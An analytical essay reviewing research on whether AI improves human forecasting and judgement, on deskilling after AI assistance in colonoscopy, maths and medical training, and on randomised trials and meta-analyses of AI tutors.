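Schoenegger and colleagues warned that combining people with AI might help only temporarily. By their account, people were much stronger than computers at chess before 1994, then for about ten years could make the key difference when working with computers, and then fell far behind. AI forecasting was weak when they ran their experiment. In a tournament earlier in 2023, GPT-4 had not done significantly better than giving every event a 50% chance.

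In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's public ranking, uses dataset questions, which are drawn from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and market questions, which are drawn from prediction platforms. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had projected overall parity for November 2026.

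*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters made those forecasts largely alone and had little chance to update them, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. The institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

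The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by having professional forecasters compete against AI systems, or bots, every season. The professionals have won every comparison so far, but their lead has almost disappeared. A team of the best bots trailed them by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring 2026 tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points that summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

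These human scores probably reflect some help from AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. De Neufville thinks the open question is how much human supervision the AI still needs.

People may still have an advantage on less conventional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. But it reports that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

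### Comparing people with a copier

When an AI forecasts this well, it isn't enough to show that people do better with it than without it. Suppose Maya's Brier score is 0.20 alone and 0.13 with an AI that would score 0.10 by itself. The AI has improved her forecasts, but she would have done better still by copying its answers. Her own contribution is the copier's score minus hers:

0.10 − 0.13 = −0.03.

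A positive number would have meant synergy.

ForecastBench offers a worked example, with a market price in place of the AI's advice. For each market question, forecasters see what the market thought ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted under a pseudonym, Dominus (2026) calculated what someone would score by submitting that price unchanged. ForecastBench converts Brier scores, after adjusting them for difficulty, to an index:

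index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A higher index is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The price shown to forecasters has an estimated Brier score of 0.0845, so a forecaster who copied it would have an index of 70.9.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, with the price | 68.1 |
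| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price raised the score of ForecastBench's own AI runs by more than 16 points. A study that compared only forecasts made with and without the price would report a large benefit, but these models would have scored higher by just repeating the price, as the copier did. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." They and Cassi AI's system scored about 5 points above the copier, so they seem to have added something beyond the price.

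Dominus also compared the forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, a harder test because that price was ten days newer than the one shown. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters did beat it without the correction. Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair for those two because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

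A forecaster can score well while adding little to what the market already predicts. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, but the system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. A forecast close to the market price doesn't by itself prove copying, since a good forecaster and a good market should often agree.

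To apply the same method to people, researchers need to record the AI's forecast on every question and score it alongside the person's. Ming's pilot comes close to doing this. The models alone scored 5.5 on average and people with access to them scored about 13.6, where lower is better, so most people would have done better to copy the models' forecasts. Even the Automators, who supposedly deferred to the models, scored 10.4, much worse than the models alone.

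Schoenegger and colleagues published the assistants' own forecasts but didn't score them on the same scale as people's. The Bitcoin question suggests that people in this study, too, would sometimes have done better by copying the assistant's answer. The superforecasting assistant's answer was 49% too low, but many of the people using it were much further off, and as a group they did no better on that question than the control group.

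### Averaging human and AI forecasts

Maya doesn't have to choose between her own forecast and the AI's, because she can average them. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) sets out the standard result for squared error: the error of an average equals the average error of its members minus a term for how much they disagree. For two forecasts, *h* from a person and *a* from an AI, this becomes

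error of the average = average of the two errors − (*h* − *a*)²/4.

Suppose Maya gives an event a 60% chance, the AI gives it 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average of their forecasts is 75%, which has a squared error of 0.0625. This is 0.0225 lower than the average of their errors, and that difference equals the squared gap between their forecasts divided by four (0.3²/4).

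Averaging therefore never does worse than picking one of the two forecasters at random. But here the AI alone would have scored 0.01. Over many questions, an equal average beats the AI only if

person's Brier score − AI's Brier score < half the average of (*h* − *a*)².

This condition is hard to meet when the AI is much better. In Ming's pilot, people alone scored 0.147 on the usual scale and the models averaged 0.055. An equal average of two such forecasters would beat the AI only if their forecasts typically differed by about 43 percentage points. Giving the AI more weight makes the condition easier to meet, but researchers need past results to work out the right weights.

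AI systems can also gain from averaging without human involvement. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages ten of its own forecasts for each question, and finds little benefit beyond the first handful. To improve on such a system, a person has to contribute different information, because the averaging has already removed much of the AI's random variation. Adding weak forecasters can reduce accuracy. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

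A simple way to combine yes-or-no judgments is to have a second person break the tie when the first disagrees with the AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how accurate this is if the people's and the AI's errors are all independent. If people are right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, the combination is right about 76% of the time, slightly better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the combination is right only 81%, because two people can outvote the AI when it is correct.

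They then applied the method to existing data from six tasks, including two sets of forecasts. On every task, it was more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone. People's errors overlapped with the AI's, so a second person often failed to correct the AI.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of how much money 30 technology projects would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. No combination of people and AI beat the best single model. But that is a hard standard, because nobody could be sure beforehand which of the many models would do best.

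People and AI can also be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts can't fix that. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, but it solved one in November.

### Forecasting without the AI

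No published study appears to have given people AI help with real forecasts for a while and then tested how well they forecast new events without it. It is therefore unknown whether AI makes people better forecasters, as opposed to giving them better forecasts while they use it. People's scores with AI are a poor guide to their skill without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people consistently did better on logic puzzles while using AI than they did alone afterwards.

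A randomised trial that ends by testing people without AI on new events could determine whether using AI improves their own forecasting. Forecasts take time to resolve, so the trial would have to last long enough for people to see how theirs turned out and learn from them.

The test would also need many questions. With only six, as in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, the result could depend on one misunderstood question, even with a thousand participants. Researchers would also have to keep the comparison group away from AI for months, which may be hardest with skilled forecasters because many already use it.

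## How well do people judge once the AI is taken away?

No forecasting study seems to have tested people without AI after a period of using it, but studies in other fields have. The best-known result comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

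### Colonoscopy in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the AI was automatically switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

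The researchers see this as a sign of deskilling. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. The rate fell at all four clinics. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They point to earlier experiments in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI and people reading mammograms missed more when they expected AI support.

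But the study had no clinics that never used AI, so any other change that winter could look like deskilling. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. If the new patients had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, detection would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled as before.

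The examinations with AI give some reason to suspect this. On AI days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. Yet AI usually raises detection a good deal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which it raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The Polish doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or there may have been fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, and add that other trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already deskilled. The drop could also be chance, so these figures can't settle the question.

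Regression to the mean may also have contributed. Detection rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two clinics where they were highest at the start, while the published counts imply falls of about 4 points and 1 point at the other two. The five female doctors account for about two thirds of the missing detections, as their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance.

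Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI on other days, and may have looked less carefully on the days without it. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but inattention should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Sánchez's review of research on AI and diagnosis found no other study that directly measured lost skill, and it calls the Polish study an early signal. But the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the results of a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal". The Polish study is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it is weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

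### Ten minutes of help

Random assignment removes most of these doubts. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues report three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on fraction problems or practice reading questions for the SAT, a US college admissions test. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and participants worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem.

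| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the AI solved fewer problems alone. The standardised effects (Cohen's d) were −0.45, −0.20 and −0.42.

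The first experiment's estimate is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak solvers in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. A small effect is therefore the better estimate for fractions. The reading result is larger but less certain, with a confidence interval for d from −0.11 to −0.73.

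Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence, because wrong answers weren't penalized and pay didn't depend on results. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. People who never struggle with a problem may also not learn what they can do. The experiments didn't test either idea.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the AI group missed out on practice. While many of them asked for answers, the control group worked through the same problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake. The control group may have improved more, without the AI group getting any worse. A third group that spent the time on something unrelated, as in Trattner's protocol for fact-checking tools, could have distinguished missed practice from a loss of ability. Without one, the experiments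 show that using the AI was worse than practising, but not that it damaged an ability people already had.

How people used the AI seemed to matter in the second experiment, but they chose for themselves how to use it, so the differences in their scores may partly reflect who they were. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the AI at all, and they solved 89%. Their experience was much like the control group's, yet they scored 12 points higher, so they were probably better or more motivated solvers to begin with. Similarly, the people who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. The three easy problems at the beginning showed no significant difference between the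 groups, but they were a crude test.

I would not extrapolate far from so short an exposure.

Participants worked on the final problems right after losing access to the AI, so the effect might fade within an hour as people readjust, or it might build up over months of daily use. They also had little reason to learn fractions. Someone who expects to need a skill at work may pay more attention to how the AI reached its answer.

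### Learning the AI's mistakes

People can also pick up errors from an AI and go on making them alone. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. In one version, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. (The colours were reversed in the other version.) Half of the students, chosen at random, judged 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI. The AI classified 50 of them correctly but wrongly called all ten samples with 40% dark cells positive. The other students judged the samples without advice, and neither group found out whether their answers were right. Everyone then judged 25 more samples alone.

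With the AI's advice, students got 35% of the critical samples wrong. Working alone afterwards, they still got 26% wrong, so about three quarters of the extra errors remained. The control group got 1% wrong in both phases. Students who had used the AI also showed its bias on samples it had never judged. When exactly half of the cells were dark, so that neither answer was correct, they gave the answer that matched the AI's bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% in the control group.

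On the other samples, the students who had used the AI made almost no errors, compared with about 2% for the control group. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a modest gain in skill. But Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a lower cut-off for calling a sample positive could alone explain both results. Suppose a student starts calling samples positive when about 40% of the cells are dark, instead of more than half. She will now get the 40% samples wrong and call the evenly split ones positive. She will also be less likely to miss a sample in which 60% are dark, because it is further above her new cut-off, even though she is no better at judging the proportion of dark cells.

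The task was very easy, and the students had been told the correct rule. Vicente and colleagues argue that if a faulty AI can mislead people here, it could do more damage in real diagnosis, where the right answer is less obvious. That is plausible, but real trainees have supervisors and test results to correct them. The simulated AI also made the same mistake every time, which gave students a consistent pattern to learn. An AI that made random errors might mislead people just as often while they used it, but affect their judgments less once it was taken away.

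The students who made the most errors tended to rate the AI as more helpful and more accurate, even when they made those errors after they had stopped using it. Their ratings would have been a poor guide to whether the AI had taught them something false.

Vicente and Matute had already found this effect in three experiments with a similar task, one with university students in a laboratory and two with people recruited online (*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 2023). Telling people that the AI can be wrong may help. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, it makes them less likely to acquire the AI's bias.

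### Does feedback help?

Another possible remedy is to tell people after each case whether they and the AI were right. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) tried this with medical students in a simulated diagnostic task. One group saw only the AI's advice, another also saw how confident the AI was, and a third saw the advice and got feedback on every case. Some cases depended on a hidden diagnostic criterion. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 221 students in these groups, who then judged 70 cases without AI.

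| Earlier help | Hidden criterion (30 cases) | Known criteria (40 cases) | All 70 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 48.0% | 78.3% | 65.3% |
| Advice and confidence | 46.2% | 80.1% | 65.5% |
| Advice and feedback | 55.8% | 74.2% | 66.3% |

On the hidden-criterion cases, students who had received feedback scored 7.8 points higher than those who had seen only advice (95% interval 0.5 to 15.1), and 9.6 points higher than those who had seen advice with the AI's confidence (3.1 to 16.1). Cabitza and Vicente conclude that feedback helped students learn the criterion from the AI.

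However, the correct answer to all 30 of those cases was "positive". As with Maya's judgments of posts, students could have scored higher just by answering "positive" more often, without learning to recognise the criterion. To rule that out, the test would have needed similar-looking cases that don't meet the criterion.

The other columns show that students who had received feedback did worse on the cases with known criteria, and that their accuracy over all 70 cases was almost the same as everyone else's. A greater readiness to say "positive" could produce this pattern, although some real learning may also have occurred. The researchers also assigned students to groups by birth month instead of using a random-number generator. This is probably harmless, but the comparison depends on birth month being unrelated to diagnostic ability.

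Feedback also works only if people learn from it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. If so, feedback may be least effective when the AI is wrong, which is when people most need it.

### Gains that outlast the AI

Other studies have found that people do better work on their own after using AI. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters for job applications, some of them with an AI tool that could produce an improved draft. On a later test without AI, the people who had used the tool wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, even though they had put less effort into practising. In a further experiment, people who had only seen an example written by the AI improved about as much as those who had practised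 with it, so the benefit seems to have come from studying a good example rather than from interacting with the AI.

This is stronger evidence of learning than most, because the comparison group practised the same skill. But cover letters follow a fairly standard form, so someone who has seen a good one can imitate its structure without becoming a better judge of writing in general.

System outages at work can show how well people perform without AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI to suggest replies. Access to the AI raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by about 15% on average. During outages, agents who had been using the AI still dealt with customers faster than they had before it arrived. The improvement was larger among those who had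 used it for longer or followed its suggestions more closely.

Those agents had apparently learned something from the suggestions, perhaps which questions to ask first or which fixes usually work. But the company did not randomly assign agents to follow the AI closely, so those who did might have improved anyway. The outage result is also about speed, not whether the agents' answers were correct.

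The longest record comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals soon began training with similar programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after 2016. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than earlier novel moves had been.

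Professionals play their matches without a program, so these are unaided decisions, and the improvement lasted for years. Some of it may come from memorised openings, although memorising sound openings is part of skill in Go. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but a sudden rise after so many flat years is hard to explain without them. Researchers can score the moves with a program much stronger than any human, but no comparable program exists for scoring judgments in medicine or politics.

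Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach an AI's knowledge more directly in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for concepts that were missing from human games but that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters first chose moves alone in positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

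This shows some transfer, because the final positions were new. But the study had only four players and no control group, so they may just have been getting used to that kind of puzzle. The study also tested whether they could use a concept on positions chosen to illustrate it, which is easier than noticing during a game that the concept applies.

### What separates gains from losses?

One programming experiment suggests that people who learn a task with AI may do worse once it is taken away than people who learned without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill that matters more as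 AI writes more of the code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some of them spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

Within the AI group, developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or who checked that they understood the code it wrote, tended to score well. Those who handed over the whole task scored much lower. In the fraction experiment, people who asked for hints also did better than those who asked for answers. Both comparisons are weakened because people chose their own way of working. The programming study also had only about 26 developers using AI, so only a handful used each style.

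Effort alone doesn't explain the results, because the people who practised cover letters with AI worked less and learned more. It may matter more whether the AI's answer contains something people can reuse, though they still have to take the trouble to find it. A good cover letter shows a writer how to organise the next one, and a surprising move in Go gives a professional something to analyse for hours. The answer to a fraction problem doesn't help with the next one unless the person also looks at how to get there.

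How well people judge without the AI also depends on how accurate it was and whether they could check its advice independently. Go players see whether a new idea wins games, and support agents see whether a fix solves the customer's problem. The medical students with the faulty AI had no such check, and they learned its mistakes as readily as they might have learned correct information.

People may also learn more when they know they will have to perform alone. Go professionals play their matches without the program, so they have good reason to understand its moves beforehand, whereas the Polish doctors could expect to have the AI back within days. No study here tested this explanation, and the doctors' results may have another cause.

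The studies' results differ partly because they compare AI use with different things. Shen and Tamkin and Liu and colleagues compared it with doing the same work unaided. The Go and chess studies compared players with their own or their predecessors' earlier play, which is an easier standard to beat. The main exception is the cover-letter experiments, where using AI beat unaided practice.

To find out which features matter, researchers need to give people the same AI and task and randomly assign how they use it. Cabitza and Vicente came close to this design, but their test couldn't distinguish learning from a readiness to say "positive". Bastani and colleagues did something similar in a school, where some classes had an AI that gave answers freely and others had one designed to give hints.

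## Do AI tutors leave students knowing more?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students attended four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

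The groups differed only in the practice part, where control classes had textbooks and notes. Other classes used either "GPT Base", a plain chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4, or "GPT Tutor", the same model with much longer instructions. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes both sets of instructions. GPT Base received the problem and instructions to help the student solve it and to follow the student's wishes carefully. Its users most often typed "What is the answer?", and it usually replied with a full solution.

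GPT Tutor also had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. Its instructions were to ask for the student's own work first, give as little help as possible at the start, and never reveal the full solution. In one problem, students had to find a line parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. If a student had made no progress, GPT Tutor was supposed to begin by asking what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

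| Group | Practice, out of 100 | Exam, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 (48% higher) | 27 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 65 (127% higher) | 32 (no detectable difference) |

The percentages look large partly because the control group scored low. The 17% drop is about 5 marks out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

Students' own impressions didn't match these results. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

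Bastani and colleagues suspected that students were copying GPT Base's answers. They asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. High-school students should catch arithmetic errors more easily than reasoning errors, yet both lowered practice scores by similar amounts, as they would if students copied answers without checking them. The reasoning errors had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. The researchers therefore think exam scores fell because students used the chatbot as a "crutch", not because it taught them wrong methods.

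### What 44 classrooms can show

The fall in exam scores is less certain than it first appeared because the researchers assigned whole classes to each tool, and students from the same class provide less information than the same number from different classes.

A standard formula shows how much less. Suppose each class has *m* students, and a share *ρ* of the variation in scores comes from differences between classes. Then *n* students provide about as much information as

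*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

students assigned one by one. With 840 students in classes of 20 and a *ρ* of 0.1, that is about 290.

Bastani and colleagues allowed for this, but their method can overstate certainty when a study has few classes. Theirs had 17 control classes, 13 GPT Base classes and 14 GPT Tutor classes. The analysis also adjusted for differences between teachers, but six of the GPT Base classes had a teacher with no class in another group, so they couldn't be compared with other groups' classes under the same teacher. In their October 2026 reanalysis, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues applied a correction that treats the GPT Base estimate as resting on about 11 independent pieces of information about how classes vary, rather than the 43 that the number of classes would suggest.

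The practice gains are still clearly above zero after the correction. GPT Base raised practice scores by 14 marks out of 100 (95% confidence interval 5 to 23) and GPT Tutor by 36 (27 to 45). The estimated exam loss with GPT Base is still 5.4 marks, but its interval now runs from a loss of 12.4 to a gain of 1.5, so the loss is no longer statistically significant. The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustment for teachers, and shrinks to 2.0 marks without it.

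Most of the interval is still below zero, so the trial is a reason to worry that plain chatbots harm learning, but it doesn't establish that they do. GPT Tutor's users scored 5 marks higher on the exam than GPT Base's users, but the interval runs from 2 marks lower to 12 marks higher, so the trial doesn't establish that GPT Tutor is safer either.

The firmest finding is that GPT Tutor's users led the control group by 36 marks during practice but had no detectable lead on an exam minutes later. The corrected interval for their exam result runs from 4.2 marks worse than the control group to 3.3 better, so at most a small part of the practice gain carried over. Because the exam came so soon, it doesn't show how the three groups would have compared a month later.

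### Trials that found gains

Students can learn more with access to an ordinary chatbot than without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. In half of the rooms, chosen at random, students could use AI. About 70% of them did, nearly always choosing ChatGPT. Everyone then took a short test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use it averaged 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others. On a longer, unannounced test a week later, they averaged 53.9%, compared with 50.0% for the others.

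Students in the AI rooms cheated more often on the first test, which the researchers estimate accounts for about a fifth of their lead. Nobody cheated on the second test, but the lead there narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). It shrank by almost half in percentage points but only from 0.28 to 0.21 standard deviations, because scores on the second, longer test were less spread out. The researchers also randomised 16 whole rooms, but their analysis did not allow for anything the students in a room had in common. That is probably less of a problem than in Turkey, since these students sat in randomly chosen seats for an hour and had no teacher.

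Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect.

Two larger programmes tested students after longer use. In a World Bank programme in Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 759 secondary students either to a control group without AI or to after-school sessions where they practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, guided by teachers. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 maths classrooms either to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons or to continue as usual. Contractor and Reyes report gains on tests without AI in both programmes. The Nigerian students also did better on their school's regular exam, which is reassuring because that exam is less likely to match what the programme practised. But some of that gain may come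 from the extra teaching. The Sierra Leone study had about as many classrooms as the Turkish one, and the same correction could make its result less certain.

Some trials compare an AI tutor with good teaching, which is a harder test. In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had students learn some material with a specially designed AI tutor and some in active-learning classes. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises the result as higher immediate gains with the tutor. In *StudentBench* (2026), students spent an hour preparing for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared the AI tutor Medly with students' usual revision for GCSE science, which British students take at about 16.

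| Trial | Compared with | When tested | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| University physics, Harvard | Active-learning classes | Immediately | Higher gains |
| GRE preparation | Human tutor | Same session | Equivalent gains |
| GCSE science | Usual revision | End of trial | 0.33 standard deviations higher |
| English, Nigeria | No AI | End of programme | 0.24 higher on the study's test, 0.21 on the school's exam |
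| Maths, Sierra Leone | Usual lessons | After eight weeks | 0.26 higher |
| Unfamiliar topics, Middlebury | Same study time without AI | Immediately and after a week | 0.28 higher, then 0.21 |
| Programming, Munich | No AI | After a 90-minute exercise | 0.01 to 0.07 lower, no detectable difference |

The table doesn't show that many students dropped out of the GCSE study, which makes its result less certain. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the last one, and the dropout rate was higher in the control group (33%) than in the AI group (28%). The true benefit could be larger or smaller than 0.33, depending on who left.

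In the Munich trial by Bassner and colleagues (2026), ChatGPT and a tutor designed for the course both helped students with the programming exercise, but students who used either one knew no more than the control group afterwards.

Very few trials tested students again after a delay. Besides the Middlebury trial, one that did was Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), which followed 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 through ten programming sessions. Learners with AI help did 1.67 standard deviations better during training, but there was no detectable difference between the groups on a test without AI straight afterwards. A week later, the AI group was 0.41 standard deviations ahead at modifying code. This might be a delayed benefit, but with so few learners it could easily be chance.

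### AI behind a human tutor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms by Google DeepMind and Eedi, an online maths platform. Google's LearnLM model drafted messages to students, and human tutors checked them before sending, approving the vast majority without edits. The trial compared this with human tutoring and with pre-written hints. The researchers describe the benefits as immediate and say they don't yet know whether they last. They add that tutors may have picked up ideas from LearnLM's drafts and used them in their own sessions, which would make the AI look less useful than it was.

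In *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang and Ribeiro, 2024), the AI advised only the tutor. The trial involved more than 700 tutors and 1,000 school students in a programme for schools that serve many low-income families. During a maths session, a tutor could press a button to get suggestions modelled on how expert teachers think. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), tutors with the AI asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

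We can't learn much from either design about a student using a chatbot alone at home. The checks may have prevented harm even where they rarely changed a message, and students can't get the answer by asking Tutor CoPilot.

### Why the averages run high

Meta-analyses of AI and learning have produced very different estimates. In *LLAMA LIMA*, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) update an analysis of maths learning every two months. The November version covers 37 studies, with an average benefit of 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.72). In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) find a benefit of 0.14 (−0.18 to 0.47) for programming, based on ten studies. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised trials in various subjects and found 0.19 (0.08 to 0.29).

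For comparison, a 2020 review by Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials that used standardised tests to evaluate educational programmes of all kinds. An average of 0.52 would make AI one of the most effective things schools have tried, so how the studies measured learning deserves a close look.

Reviews of this research have a poor record. Wang and Fan (2025) reported large benefits from ChatGPT in one of the most cited meta-analyses on the subject. As Strohmaier and colleagues recount, other researchers took six days to publish a reanalysis showing signs of substantial publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results don't get published. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026. O'Neill (2026) then audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses on AI in education and found serious problems in all of them.

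**Some tests allowed the AI.** In three of the ten programming studies, students in the AI group could use it in the final exam, so those exams measured assisted accuracy, not learning. A few such studies can change the average a lot. If seven equally weighted studies found no effect and three found an effect of 0.5 because students still had the AI, the average would be 0.15, about what Maier and colleagues report. Whether the exam allowed AI was also the most influential study feature they examined. By contrast, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, detected no difference between studies that used different measurement tools, though it may have had too few studies of each kind to detect one.

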